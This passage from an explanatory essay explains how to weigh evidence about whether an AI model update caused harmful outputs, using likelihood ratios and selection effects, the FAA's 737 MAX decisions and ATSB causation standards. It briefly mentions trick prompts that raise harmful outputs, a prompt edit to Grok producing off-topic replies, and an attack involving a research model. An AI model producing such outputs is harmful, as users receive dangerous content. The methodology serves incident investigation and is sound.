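That is not the same as a 14 in 15 chance that there was a fault. The chance also depends on the prior odds, which are the odds of a fault before the investigator saw the counts. If about one in 100 of the developer's past updates introduced a fault like this, the prior odds are roughly 1 to 100. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

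1/100 × 14 = 0.14.

To turn odds into a probability, the investigator divides them by one plus the odds. Here that is 0.14/1.14, or 12 percent, so the update is probably fine. More harmful outputs would change the answer quickly:

| Harmful outputs in 200 conversations | Likelihood ratio for the fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 14 | 12% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 93% |
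| 3 | 141,000 | 99.9% |

Investigators may disagree about the prior odds of a fault. After one harmful output, prior odds of 1 to 10 would give a 58 percent probability of a fault, and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would give 1.4 percent. After three harmful outputs, the probability is above 99 percent with either prior. An investigator can report the likelihood ratio separately so that readers can multiply it by their own prior odds.

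The assumed rate of harm under the fault, one in 100 conversations, also needs a source, ideally replays on the updated system. Otherwise, someone could choose the rate that best fits the counts after seeing them. For one harmful output, the best-fitting rate is one in 200, which raises the likelihood ratio only to 19, still too little to overcome prior odds of 1 to 100. For three harmful outputs, lowering the assumed rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the likelihood ratio from 141,000 to about 840.

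The likelihood ratio also compares only the explanations that someone thought of. Suppose the update was harmless, but a trick prompt spread online the same day and raised the rate of harmful outputs to one in 100. Three harmful outputs would be equally likely under this explanation and under a fault in the update, so the counts can't distinguish the two, but running the same conversations on the old version could.

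### When the calculation fails

An investigator who knows of three harmful outputs from complaints can't tell which explanation the evidence favors without knowing how many conversations took place. With 200 conversations, the evidence favors the fault by 141,000 to 1. With about 1,390 it favors neither explanation, and with 2,000 it favors normal behavior by about 430 to 1.

Even that last figure is misleading, because a likelihood ratio can be large when both explanations fit the data poorly. In 2,000 conversations, the system would normally produce 0.2 harmful outputs on average, and the fault would produce 20. Neither fits the three observed, and a rate of about one in 700 would fit much better than both.

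How the conversations were selected matters just as much. If a search selected 200 conversations because each contained a harmful output, all 200 would contain one with or without the fault. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the transcripts would be no evidence of a fault, however alarming they were.

A milder kind of selection is easier to miss. Suppose the developer has thousands of business customers, and the investigator examines one customer's 200 conversations because that customer complained about a harmful output. The sample is then certain to contain at least one harmful output, and the chance that it contains exactly one is 99 percent if the system is normal and 31 percent if it has the fault. A single harmful output therefore favors normal behavior by about 3 to 1, whereas in an unselected sample it favored the fault by 14 to 1. Three harmful outputs would still favor the fault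 by about 3,200 to 1, enough to make the fault 97 percent likely from the same prior odds.

The investigator should also check that the three outputs are separate events. If one user sent the same prompt until it worked three times, the outputs are closer to one observation than to three, and the ratio is closer to 14 than to 141,000.

### Rare and serious

A rare problem can matter more than a common one. With 100 million conversations a day, a stray foreign character in one conversation per thousand would annoy 100,000 people. Dangerous advice in one conversation per ten million would reach only ten people, but could easily be the more urgent problem.

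For the same reason, a developer shouldn't always wait for a finding before acting. Suppose a faulty update would seriously injure 50 people in a week. If there is a 12 percent chance that the update is faulty, leaving it in place for a week means six expected injuries. Going back to the old version for that week is probably worth it, even though the update is probably harmless.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, faced a decision of this kind in 2018. On October 29, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed near Jakarta and killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The same thing had happened on the plane's previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor that MCAS was driving and landed safely. According to FAA (2022), the agency concluded from this that an average crew could cope. On November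 7 it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, while it waited for a permanent fix.

The FAA completed a risk analysis of the 737 MAX on December 3. It forecast 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives the main assumptions. The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years. It also assumed that pilots would have the emergency directive but Boeing would never fix the MCAS software, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake.

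The FAA let the plane keep flying. On a form reprinted in a U.S. House hearing record, it described the fleet risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until the software changed, which it expected by July 2019. In February of that year, the FAA's head of aviation safety told two members of Congress that the crash was a "one-off." On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after finding a possible link between the crashes.

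It is tempting to conclude that the FAA expected 15 crashes and accepted them. But the forecast described what would happen if nobody fixed the software, and the analysis was meant to set a timeline for the fix, according to Good Morning America's *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system broken*. Most of the 15 crashes also lay decades ahead, when the fleet would be much larger. If every aircraft flew for 30 years, the forecast rate was

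15.4 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 9,400 aircraft-years.

The fleet grew from about 240 to 387 aircraft in the 19 weeks between the two crashes. At the forecast rate, the chance of another crash in that period was about 1.2 percent.

That figure is only as reliable as the assumption about crews. At the December 2019 hearing, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that after the first crash, crews had one success and one failure, a success rate of 50 percent instead of the assumed 99. This comparison has its own selection problem, because the crash was what prompted people to look at the record, so the sample was bound to include a failure. Excluding the crash leaves a single success, which favors a 1 percent failure rate over a 50 percent one by only about 2 to 1. In December 2018, the FAA had very little evidence for either rate.

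If the forecast rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, a 50 percent failure rate means 770 crashes over the life of the fleet and a 45 percent chance of at least one within those 19 weeks. The Ethiopian crash therefore favored a 50 percent rate over a 1 percent rate by about 38 to 1. The true rate may have been in between.

Better evidence had existed since 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic." The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had followed its process but lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react. A former FAA engineer told The Columbian that, for a different analysis, he had asked several pilots how often crews would fail. Their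 answers varied hugely, and he settled on a rate of 1 in 100.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's method did not fully account for uncertainty when comparing its results with risk thresholds, and recommended a written protocol for doing so. Defending the 2018 decision, Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis had reached consistent conclusions and that both organizations had followed the established process. That may be true, but a process that turns one guess about pilots into a forecast of 15.4 crashes makes the guess look like a measurement. An AI developer can make the same mistake by multiplying an assumed failure rate by the number of users. It should repeat the calculation with the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence and see whether its decision would change.

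### Four possible findings

An investigator can usually reach one of four findings about the behavior behind an incident:

| Finding | Least evidence needed | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Typical across use | A rate from a random sample or full search of traffic, with a known denominator and checked labels, and similar rates in the main kinds of conversation | Change the model or its general safeguards |
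| Typical in an identified situation | Replays or a case-control comparison showing a clearly higher rate in that situation than in similar ones without the suspected trigger | Remove the trigger or add a safeguard for that situation |
| Result of a change or fault | A higher rate after the change than before, measured the same way, and a test that ties the rise to the change | Reverse the change or repair the fault |
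| Undetermined | A list of the explanations that remain and of the records or tests that could separate them | Temporary safeguards, and better records |

"Typical" doesn't have to mean frequent, so the finding should state the rate as well as the comparison class.

An incident can fit more than one finding. If an update raises the rate of harm in very long conversations from 5 to 75 percent and changes nothing else, the harm is both typical in that situation and the result of a change. The report should give both findings, because reversing the update would still leave the original 5 percent rate.

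The third finding requires more evidence than timing alone. The edit to Grok's prompt meets the standard for the replies about South Africa, because it specified their subject, but not for the remarks about the Holocaust.

A finding of "undetermined" also needs evidence, or a developer could choose it to avoid an awkward answer. The investigators from METR and Redwood couldn't replay the research model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Because the reason is specific, readers can tell which question stayed open and who could have kept it answerable.

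Australian accident investigators have a useful standard for how sure an investigator has to be. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. Bills (2007) puts the required probability at more than 66 percent. With prior odds of 1 to 100, one harmful output in the 200 conversations falls far short of that threshold, but two are enough to meet it.

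The ATSB separates two questions, whether a factor existed and whether it had an influence. An AI investigator should do the same, because a real fault need not have caused a particular harmful output. If the rate is p₀ without the fault and p₁ with it, and the fault only adds harmful outputs, the share of them that it causes is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

When a fault raises the rate of harmful outputs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it causes 99 percent of the harmful outputs that follow. If it only doubles the rate, it causes half of them. An investigator could be certain that an update made the system worse and still be unable to say, at the 66 percent standard, that it caused the output that harmed a particular user. A fault that triples the rate just meets that standard, at 67 percent. These percentages assume that nothing else distinguishes one harmful output from another. A log entry, or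 a replay of the conversation on the versions before and after the update, may give a better answer.

### Does frequency show cause or blame?

Baselines provide only limited evidence of who or what was responsible for an incident. Investigators learned that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS from flight recorder data, not from the FAA's forecast. Blame depends even less on frequency. A developer may deserve blame for a harm that happened once, after it ignored a warning, but not for a common harm that nobody could have foreseen.

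Safety investigators often deliberately keep blame out of their work. Walker and Bills, in a 2008 report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describe the bureau as an independent, no-blame body. The ATSB told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it judges whether each factor contributed to the next one in the causal chain. Inquiries into responsibility generally ask how each factor relates to the accident itself. The two approaches can lead to different findings. Suppose a misleading prompt probably caused a mistaken belief, the belief probably caused an attack, and the attack probably caused a data loss. If each link has a 70 percent chance of being real, and the links are independent, the chance that all three are real is about 34 percent. That evidence may justify fixing the prompt, but it would be hard to hold the prompt's author responsible for the loss.

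Frequency does show which remedy can work. Reversing an update can't fix a behavior that was just as common before it. In the case-control example about children's medicine, 120 of the 200 wrong doses followed a search that returned a page of adult doses. If the page caused the whole difference in risk, blocking such pages would cut those 120 to about nine. The total would fall from 200 to 89, so the developer would need another remedy for the rest.

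The choice between remedies for the 737 MAX also depended on how often crews mishandled a mistaken activation. If the rate was one in 100, instructions to pilots could keep the risk of another crash to a few percent until the new software arrived. If it was one in two, the plane would not have been safe to fly in the meantime even with the instructions, and the FAA would have needed to ground it in 2018.
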